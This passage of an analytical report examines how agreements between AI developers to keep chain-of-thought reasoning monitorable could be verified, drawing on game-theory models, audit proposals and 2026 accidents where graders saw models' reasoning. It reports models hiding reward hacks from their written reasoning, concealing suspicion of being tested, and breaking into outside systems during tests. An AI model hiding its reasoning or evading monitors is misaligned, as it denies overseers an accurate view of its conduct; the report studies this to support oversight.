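The governments keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability every year. The follower is still six months behind, but a secret programme launched later would move faster. It would catch up in 12 months if launched at the start of the pause, and in 5.74 months if launched two years later.

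| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, but it would be so burdensome that both governments would prefer to race, which has a payoff of 1.0.

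A fixed deadline for detection can therefore become useless during the life of an agreement. Suppose the governments decide at the start that finding a breach within a year is good enough. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the inspectors have met their deadline, but the follower had already caught up 8.61 months after breaking out.

How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, after which the pause is too close to its end for the model to apply. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation cannot begin. With a one-month delay in restarting, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay, until month 10.9. If the two governments also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable, and in Gan's example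 it lasts until month 25.5.

The threat to respond must also be credible. In the main example, the leader restarts after a timely finding because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tries the risks implied by the underlying scenario, in which racing from the start has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than race, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. Alder could face a similar problem. If it keeps its chains of thought free of penalties because it thinks penalizing them is dangerous, Birch may doubt that Alder would ever retaliate by adding penalties of its own.

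### Being overtaken may not mean losing

Gan assumes in his model that the leader loses its position when the follower draws level, but points out that the model of technical progress does not itself produce this loss. If the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it. But after restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. A follower that has moved ahead has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

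The argument therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it against its rival before either finished. If all that matters is who finishes first, the follower's breach would not decide the outcome in this example, even if the leader discovered it late.

The model also covers a single round of decisions and has no punishment after a late finding, so a cheater that gets past the window keeps its gains. The theory of repeated games relies on later responses to cheating, and Gan notes that repeatedly renewing the agreement could make cooperation easier. But the model also leaves out false findings, which could make cooperation harder.

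### From governments on pause to companies in training

Rival companies may be more closely matched than Gan's two governments. A follower still six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so cooperation could not begin at the original cost. At half that cost, the shortest workable window falls to 3.45 months and an agreement becomes possible, but the leader would have less than a month to restart.

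If the two sides are equal, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress from the start of the scenario. If a six-month lead is enough, cooperation is never supportable at the original monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

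Alder has more time to detect a breach when the agreement covers a training practice than when it covers a pause. If one side breaks a pause, its rival has stopped developing, so all of the cheater's progress adds to its lead. Under an agreement on a training practice, Alder and Birch both keep developing, and Birch gains only the extra speed that comes from skipping the practice. If skipping it made Birch's progress 10% faster, Birch would be 1.2 months ahead after a year and would need five years to get six months ahead. If skipping it made Birch 50% faster, a six-month lead would take one year. These percentages are only examples, but the argument that late detection makes such agreements fail is much more convincing for a practice that slows development a lot than for one that slows it a little.

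However, even a small lead could matter if progress accelerates. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the range of capabilities and only about three to cover the second. A lead of about a month would matter little early on but a lot near the end.

Alder's response would also be slower than the one in Gan's main example. Alder would have to change its scoring rules and then train a model under them, so some of the response window would pass before the response had any effect on Birch.

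### Near prizes and distant prizes

The size and distance of the prize also matter in evolutionary models of the AI race. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race that takes many steps. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures, at a cost, or skips them and moves faster, risking a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers share a small benefit every round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize.

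Some developers always follow the procedures and some never do. The rest follow them in the first round and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to imitate strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread. In the standard examples, a safe developer moves one step a round and an unsafe one moves 1.5. The benefit is 4 a round and the prize is 10,000.

With a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a step, far more than the ordinary benefit. A reciprocator that meets an unsafe rival is half a step behind after the first round. It then skips the safety procedures too, but both now move at the same speed, so it never catches up and loses the whole prize. When the maximum risk of disaster is 75%, unsafe developers make up 81% of the population in the long run, although everyone would do better if all were safe. Unsafe developers disappear when the maximum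 risk is 90%, because skipping the procedures is then too dangerous for the developers themselves.

In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a point per step, so losing it hardly matters, and a reciprocator protects itself from the second round onwards. Reciprocity then helps keep developers acting safely even when outside monitoring rarely catches anyone. When monitoring is weak, reciprocators do better than developers that always act safely, because an unsafe rival can exploit a reciprocator only once.

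Developers in these models see their rival's move after a single round. Reciprocity fails in the short race even with that delay, so faster detection after the fact would not make it work. A longer delay would put the unsafe developer further ahead. More competitors also make things worse, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

A later version, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), finds that in the short race reciprocators do not change the conditions under which safety prevails, even when a disaster harms the other participants too. A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), again finds that adding a reciprocal strategy does not improve safety, and concludes that the race needs additional measures.

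The models leave out much of what real companies do. The developers in them copy what has worked for others, whereas Birch can think ahead and negotiate. The sharp result for the short race also depends on the winner taking everything, however narrow the margin. If second place were worth nearly as much as first, half a step would matter little. The disagreement with the more optimistic view is therefore partly about how much of the reward comes as yearly revenue and how much goes to a single winner at the end.

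In a laboratory version of the AI race, people responded to a rival's unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it raised the participant's own risk of a setback. The results did not support the two preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and the participants' attitudes to it.

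In exploratory analysis, participants' odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high after their opponent had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also chose it more often, though the evidence for this was weaker and depended on what they had chosen before. If companies behave similarly, a hidden breach could undermine the agreement before anyone discovers it. Alder would see only that it was falling behind and might drop the practice for that reason alone.

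### Keeping the cheater's lead small

Speed of detection matters in these arguments because it limits the lead that a cheater can build. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, express this as a condition on the cheater's chance of winning. They consider two states or blocs with an agreement on AI development. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race is worth W. If one side defects, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and both race. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, as is losing. Cooperation is stable when

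W × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. If detection is fast, that chance stays close to 0.5, because the other side can start racing almost at once. If detection is slow, the defector can build a substantial lead, and its chance of winning may rise well above that threshold.

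The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit falls to 0.56, and even a modest lead would make defection worthwhile. A higher risk of catastrophe makes defection less attractive. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, a risk above one third would deter even a side certain to win if both survived. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe is unrealistic. Most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than the formula suggests.

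Aarne and Petrie also compare two ways of enforcing an agreement through hardware. The chips could only verify what each side is doing, or they could block forbidden work outright. If one side secretly found a way around the blocking, its rival's chips would still obey the rules, and the defector's lead would grow until the rival freed itself. Under verification alone, the rival can abandon the restrictions as soon as it detects the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the verification-only agreement to be more stable because it is easier to leave, provided that detection is fast.

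Birch's incentive to cheat likewise depends on how much each undetected month improves its chance of winning. Suppose Alder and Birch start with even chances and each month adds two percentage points to Birch's. With a win worth 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating would become worthwhile if the breach stayed hidden for about 12 months. With a win worth 2, less than three months would be enough.

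## The case for rules whose breach shows before release

The observation lag depends partly on what the parties promised, though the optimistic and pessimistic arguments both take it as given and ask whether an agreement can survive it. Suppose Birch adds its penalties with four months of training left, its staff then use the model for two months, and outside researchers work out what happened a year after release. The lag is 18 months. If the agreement had required a test before staff could use the model, Alder might have learned of a problem after four months. If it had limited something that an inspector can read in the training plan, Alder might have known before training began. Developers who fear late detection could therefore agree on rules that somebody can check early. But the rules that are easiest to check early do not always protect the chain of thought.

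### A test of the model or a limit on its design

*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a mid-2026 online exchange, covered two competing rules of this kind (neuralese is another name for latent reasoning). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, opened it by proposing an outcome rule, based on how well monitoring still works, however the model was trained. Developers would use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it.

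In the test, the model gets an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, while a monitor of about the same capability watches for anything suspicious. The monitor can use any interpretability techniques (methods for reading a model's internal computation) that the developer uses in practice. The developer first trains or prompts the model to do the side task as well as it can without alerting the monitor, because the test measures whether the model could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to. Hubinger considers this step, called elicitation, the trickiest to specify. It should match the pressure to evade monitors that the model would realistically face in training, so a developer that has put pressure on the chain of thought would have to apply similar pressure in the test.

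Hubinger thinks latent reasoning and training on the chain of thought are bad almost entirely because they could help a model hide sabotage. Defenders of these methods mostly say monitoring would still work. If they are right, their models should pass. A developer whose model failed could improve its monitors or undo the change that caused the failure.

Under this rule, Birch's penalties would not themselves be a breach. If they made the model too hard to monitor, Birch could not use it, and nobody would have to reconstruct how Birch had trained it. Alder would still need to know that Birch had run the test honestly. Hubinger suggested starting with something less than a full ban, such as a joint statement by the developers, but Alder could not learn this from a statement alone.

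One reply argued for adding an architecture rule, a promise not to train models with latent reasoning. Its main argument was that disputes over a model that already exists are hard to win, because many people have worked hard on it and the company has strong reasons to ship it. People can dispute how much elicitation is fair in a sabotage test and what the result implies for real use, and they would have the same dispute over every new model. Undoing an architecture means repeating an extremely expensive training run, so the reply predicted that companies would take half-measures instead, such as a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability. It also objected that sabotage tests cover only behaviours that their designers thought of, whereas readable reasoning can reveal problems that nobody was looking for.

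*Monitorability Is Trainable* gives some support to the idea of repairing a finished model, because two of the degraded models it improved resembled Birch's. One had learned to compress its reasoning, and the other had been trained against a monitor. Birch's managers could still disagree about how much improvement was enough, with a launch date approaching.

Hubinger answered that it is easier to get a technique removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. The other side agreed that evidence would help but doubted it would arrive in time. A new architecture might barely change the first model but make each later generation improve faster at reasoning it does not write down. If that ability grew by 10% a generation under the old design and 20% under the new one, the new design would be 9% ahead after one generation and 42% ahead after four. By the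 time anyone noticed, a company might depend too heavily on the architecture to give it up.

A breach of the architecture rule can be detected earlier, because it can show in the design before there is a model to dispute. Hubinger's rule covers more ways of losing monitorability, and the reply proposed combining the two. It also suggested that, instead of promising to reach a pass mark, developers publish monitorability results for the models they use internally, perhaps with a third party vouching for the methods. Developers would then have less reason to dispute their scores, and could include experimental tests that are too unsettled to decide whether a model may be used.

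### Measuring how much reasoning a design can hide

Another participant doubted that anyone could write consistent, enforceable rules against either neuralese or training on the chain of thought, because both terms are vague. For architectures, at least, there is a precise measure called opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A model can do many calculations side by side, but some have to wait for the results of others. The depth of a computation is the length of the longest chain of calculations that must happen in order. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain that does not pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written word.

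To count the steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the two pairs can be added side by side and then combined. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a simple function applied to the result.
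- The second takes 4, a multiplication, two steps of addition and the function again.
- The output takes 3, a multiplication and two steps of addition.

The total is 9. The published figures are upper limits, because a better arrangement might compute the same thing in fewer steps, and finding the shortest one is usually impractical.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 for the smallest, with about 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with about 27 billion. Depth therefore grows much more slowly than size. The length of the text also has little effect. For the smallest model, the limit is

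4,370 + 8 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a model reads and writes. Doubling the text adds only 8 steps.

A recurrent design, which passes internal results from one token to the next without writing them down, can have a depth that grows in proportion to T. If a model reasons in unreadable internal states, the chain can run through all of its reasoning. A persistent memory that nobody can read removes the limit. These differences are large enough for a rule to separate such designs from ordinary transformers without settling every detail of how depth is counted.

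The definition still depends on what counts as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard. Roughly, a point in the computation counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and its developers have not since added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat its output as a different kind of data. An assessor can apply this standard before training begins, using only the architecture, the training recipe and the plan for deployment.

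The same standard would miss Birch's breach. Sheffield and colleagues state that ordinary post-training does not affect the measure, including aggressive length penalties and direct supervision of the chain of thought, even if these make the text illegible. Birch could disclose its opaque serial depth accurately while penalising both the length and the content of its model's reasoning. The measure's designers accepted this limitation so that the measure would be clear enough to judge in advance, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

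Research at OpenAI also suggests that an architecture rule would not be enough. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Some architectural changes improved the first ability, but so did better prediction of text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) similarly reports that a model with an unusual architecture keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but that extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes might change that.

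### What the Astra dispute lacked

The dispute over OpenAI's Astra shows why a number could be useful. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, The Information reported on the model's looped design shortly before its release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki later said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

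The industry's written norm on this was too loose to settle the matter. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, recommended that developers publish evaluations of chain-of-thought monitorability and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It also recommended that, "all else equal", they prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until interpretability offers similar insight. The Forum added that other considerations might override its recommendations, such as the possible safety benefits of grading a model's reasoning steps.

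A developer could follow these norms and still use a looped architecture or grade the chain of thought if it judged that all else was not equal, and no outsider could say it had committed a breach. If an agreement had capped opaque serial depth at twice GPT-4's, Pachocki's statement would have been a claim of compliance that an outsider could check before training. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, similarly urged Pachocki during the dispute to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications".

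### What the proposed checks would examine

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo sketch verification measures for voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. The kind of coordination needed depends on what they call the monitorability tax, the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable compared with the benefit to society. They recommend that, whatever the size of the tax, developers publish monitorability results in system cards and governments start building the infrastructure for verification.

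System cards are the least intrusive option. Davies and Bearman recommend disclosing how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the chain of thought helps them. OpenAI has promised to include monitorability evaluations in the cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, and has added results to some earlier cards. But rivals would see none of this until training and internal use were over. The EU's code of practice turns this kind of reporting into a filing to the AI Office, the regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

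Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would involve third parties earlier. They would verify the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months before. They could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report wrongdoing. They would also review the company's evidence on monitorability and run their own experiments. Redwood Research suggests reviews about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases depth. A change of architecture would take up to six months to appear in a scheduled review, or three on average if changes are equally likely at any time. The experiments might show that Birch's model had become harder to monitor, but not necessarily why.

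An auditor with access to Birch's training records could look for the cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors see training processes, governance records and model internals, and interview staff. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, involves deeper access and less reliance on the company's word. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings. When the paper appeared in January 2026, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally feasible.

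A promise about scoring rules is hard to audit at the lower levels, because a company can omit a relevant fact from what it chooses to show auditors. An AAL-2 audit could find Birch's penalties, but a clean report would not prove that there were none. Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if the system changes, so Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. To get early warning, Alder and Birch would have to specify that a change to the scoring rules counts as major.

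Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose much more frequent reports on how companies use their computing power. Companies would log every job on their chips and publish, perhaps every two weeks, the shares that went to improving capabilities, serving customers and other uses. A third-party auditor would verify the figures, and each company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. In their illustration, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat.

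With fortnightly reports, Alder could learn of a large, forbidden training run within a few weeks. But the reports wouldn't reveal Birch's penalties, because a training run counts as capabilities research whether or not its scoring rule applies to the chain of thought. The private logs would be more useful than the published totals, since entries for research jobs include the code and datasets. An auditor allowed to read that code for another purpose might find the penalties there.

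Resident inspectors would have that permission from the start. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection for an agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, work logs, staff messages and records of computing use. They could question employees and examine post-training directly. An inspector who knew to look for penalties on the chain of thought could find them during the run, perhaps within days.

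| Check | Who carries it out | Timing | Evidence about Birch's penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's sabotage test | The developer, unless the parties appoint an outsider | Before internal use | Their effect, if large enough |
| Monitorability results in system cards | The developer | At release | Symptoms |
| Redwood Research's reviews | Third parties | About every six months | None from depth; symptoms from experiments |
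| Audits under Brundage and colleagues' scheme | Independent auditors | Periodically and after major changes | The penalties themselves, if access covers scoring rules |
| Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures | The developer and an auditor | Every two weeks | None in the published figures |
| Choussat and Khoja's resident inspection | Inspectors on site | Continuously | The penalties themselves |

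Checking more often can make up for weaker checks, but only if the checks examine something that could reveal the breach. Suppose each six-monthly audit has a 30% chance of finding Birch's penalties, and each lighter, fortnightly review of the scoring code has a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, the audits have a 51% chance of finding the penalties within a year, and the reviews have a 74% chance. Both exceed the 50% needed to deter Birch under the earlier payoffs, provided that Alder has a year to respond. If Alder has only three months, the chances fall to 15% for the audits and 26% for the reviews, which are too low to deter Birch. A fortnightly report on computing use would not reveal the penalties in either period.

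### Perplexity as a shared limit

Developers can also measure perplexity, OpenAI's preferred metric, before release. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed it as a common metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Perplexity can be measured on the base model, which is the result of the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop a model before the later phases if developers disclosed their results promptly.

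Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in response, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that using them as a limit had three drawbacks: the measure misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the first objection some quantitative support, estimating that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity has risen 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

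For Alder and Birch, the third objection is the most serious. Birch adds its penalties during reinforcement learning, after the base model's perplexity is fixed, so that measure cannot reveal them. A limit that made developers rely more on reinforcement learning would also give them more reason to cut back on long reasoning during it. However, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better base-model perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. A limit might therefore slow the growth of hidden reasoning, even though it would not protect written reasoning.

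### Secrecy, cost and the supply of auditors

The checks that could reveal Birch's penalties would also expose most of its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between transparency and security in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in one another's data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious work. One scheme would combine special verification hardware with a jointly verified data centre that could run checks without revealing the underlying data.

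Choussat and Khoja think governments need not wait, because human inspectors could do the work now. They disagree with Harack and colleagues mostly about how much secrecy an agreement has to preserve. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that even very sensitive uses of AI might need protection. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets already leak through staff turnover, publications and espionage, so inspectors would change little. That argument is weaker for two companies than for two governments. Alder has no intelligence service, and a detailed report on Birch's training could reveal techniques it would not otherwise learn.

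But Alder needs only a reliable answer to whether Birch kept the promise, not the details. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Redwood's interviews would reveal even less. They would probably work better for architecture, which many engineers on a project would know about, than for a penalty that a few people had added to the scoring code.

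Complying can cost much more than the inspections. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. If savings on that scale were available at the frontier, a ban on such designs could make a developer pay two to ten times as much for the same performance. Developers would be strongly tempted to break the ban, which is a reason to want early checks but also to doubt that they would sign. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the contributors to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report was undecided about the effort as a whole, thought it could backfire, and wanted better estimates of the savings. Another limit is how much parties will pay for monitoring.

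Early checks can also save money. Redwood points out that a company can abandon an unsuitable architecture more cheaply in the early stages of research. Removing a penalty from the scoring code costs even less if an inspector finds it in the first week of a run, before the company has paid for the rest.

Qualified auditors are scarce as well. Brundage and colleagues say one of the most urgent problems is how to increase their number quickly without lowering quality. They recommend an accreditation programme, an official body to oversee auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Choussat and Khoja propose that AI agents search company records and pass possible violations to human inspectors. This would help inspectors handle the volume of material, but the agents would need a definition of a breach, and people would still have to decide unclear cases.

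## How long a skipped training practice can stay hidden

No developers have yet signed an agreement like Alder and Birch's, so nobody has measured how long a breach of one stays hidden. The closest evidence comes from accidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported in 2026, in which part of their training unintentionally exposed a model's chain of thought to whatever was scoring it. Their reports give some idea of how such faults are discovered and how little an outsider could have done to find them.

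### Three accidental breaches

In reinforcement learning, a model practises in many environments, each a type of task with its own code for calculating the reward. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error in some environments had given this code access to the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected about 8% of training episodes, or attempts at a task, all of which involved operating software through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward came from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response, so reasoning that people would dislike could have lowered the reward. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

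Anthropic's description of the error leaves out who found it and how. The company used monitors during training to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In Anthropic's tests, they caught about 90% of realistic hacks. But the monitors are meant to detect bad behaviour by the model, and this error was in what the reward code could read.

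A separate, much smaller error also exposed chains of thought during Opus 4.6's training, in fewer than 0.01% of samples and mostly near the end of the run. Anthropic reported the smaller error in the model's system card in February, two months before it disclosed the larger one.

OpenAI's accident involved graders, language models that read the record of an episode and score it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some graders had access to the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. For one of these, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and applied it to past training runs. By then, OpenAI had released the affected models.

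In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and did not lead to a production model. Google has not said publicly who noticed the mistake, but it measured the effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

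If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a slight improvement while the total rose. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the scoring, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

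Google's accident therefore supports the fear about Birch's penalties, but it doesn't show how long they would stay hidden. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accidents are better evidence about the delay.

### How much time passed

The dates allow only a rough estimate of how long the error stayed hidden. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026. The company gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to the system card passage quoted in *joanv's shortform*. It disclosed the error on the day it publicly announced the model.

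| Fault | Starting point | Disclosure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exposed reasoning, Opus 4.6 | Release, February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 38 to 65 days |
| Anthropic's exposed reasoning, Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| OpenAI's graders, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Release, date not established | After 7 April 2026 | Unknown |
| Google's misapplied penalty | Date of run not published | October 2026 | Unknown |

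Redwood's review refers to Anthropic's disclosure, so OpenAI's disclosure came after 7 April. The first two figures are minimums for the observation lag, which starts when the breach does. In both cases the error was already affecting training some weeks or months before the starting point in the table.

A different fault at Anthropic has a clearer beginning. During some cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which models had broken into outside systems. The company disclosed these incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. These included a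 fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic took about seven months to find that incident and about eight to publish it. The company had complete access to the records and, by July, was looking for this kind of incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which a rival would not have had. It used a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read and found nothing else as serious.

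### Why the released models gave little away

An outsider who suspected in March 2026 that something had gone wrong in Opus 4.6's training would have had very little evidence to examine. Even Anthropic, with the model's weights, its full reasoning and the training records, does not know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. It may have had no effect. In office tasks, for example, a grader that checks only whether the work got done has no reason to base its score on what the model was thinking. A grader with broader criteria, such as good conduct, might well lower the score for a stated intention to cheat.

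In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview did just as well at mathematics when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning. But a model that had learned to leave something out of its reasoning could also pass this test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated that it suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing anything about it. Outside researchers cannot use such tools on a model whose weights are private.

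Even if an outsider had shown that a model's reasoning left out important things, the omissions could have arisen without any breach. Developers train new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and the new models can pick up their habits. Anthropic traces one such influence on Mythos Preview back through several generations to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Training on final answers can also affect the reasoning. Redwood Research thinks both mechanisms could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and it warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on that one practice.

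The best way to separate these causes is to train the model again without the fault and compare the results. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google also had a comparable run. Nobody outside these companies could afford to do the same at full scale or would have the training data.

### What OpenAI's evidence could miss

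OpenAI investigated whether the exposure had made its models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Its main evidence was that seeing the chain of thought made no clearly measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agreed, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

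A very weak pressure could still have an effect if the training run was long enough. Two graders with slightly different instructions will disagree anyway, perhaps 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss an effect if access to the reasoning changed 1% of scores. A frontier model may undergo so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds what most published experiments have used. OpenAI knows how much it used but treats the figure as commercially sensitive.

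In Redwood's example, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only then. Since the grader scored 1.5% of all episodes, the penalty would apply in about 15 episodes per million. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Over a long run, the model might learn to stop mentioning this wish, with no change in the rest of its reasoning or in its monitorability score. Redwood considers something like this plausible but unlikely, and tentatively puts the probability at 3%.

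OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to distort a chain of thought. All but one graded more samples than had been graded for any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured, including how confident the reasoning sounds, did not change much. Redwood would like to see similar experiments on rarer and more worrying content, which might respond to training at a different speed.

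How convincing this case is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found it very reasonable if one assumes that the missing details would support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people. Alder would have to be almost as suspicious of Birch, because the point of verifying an agreement is to avoid relying on the other party's word. A report that satisfies a friendly reviewer might therefore do little to reassure a competitor.

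### When only the trend changes

Latent reasoning could take even longer to show up in a model's behaviour. One contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argued that a new architecture may change only how fast unwritten reasoning improves from one generation to the next.

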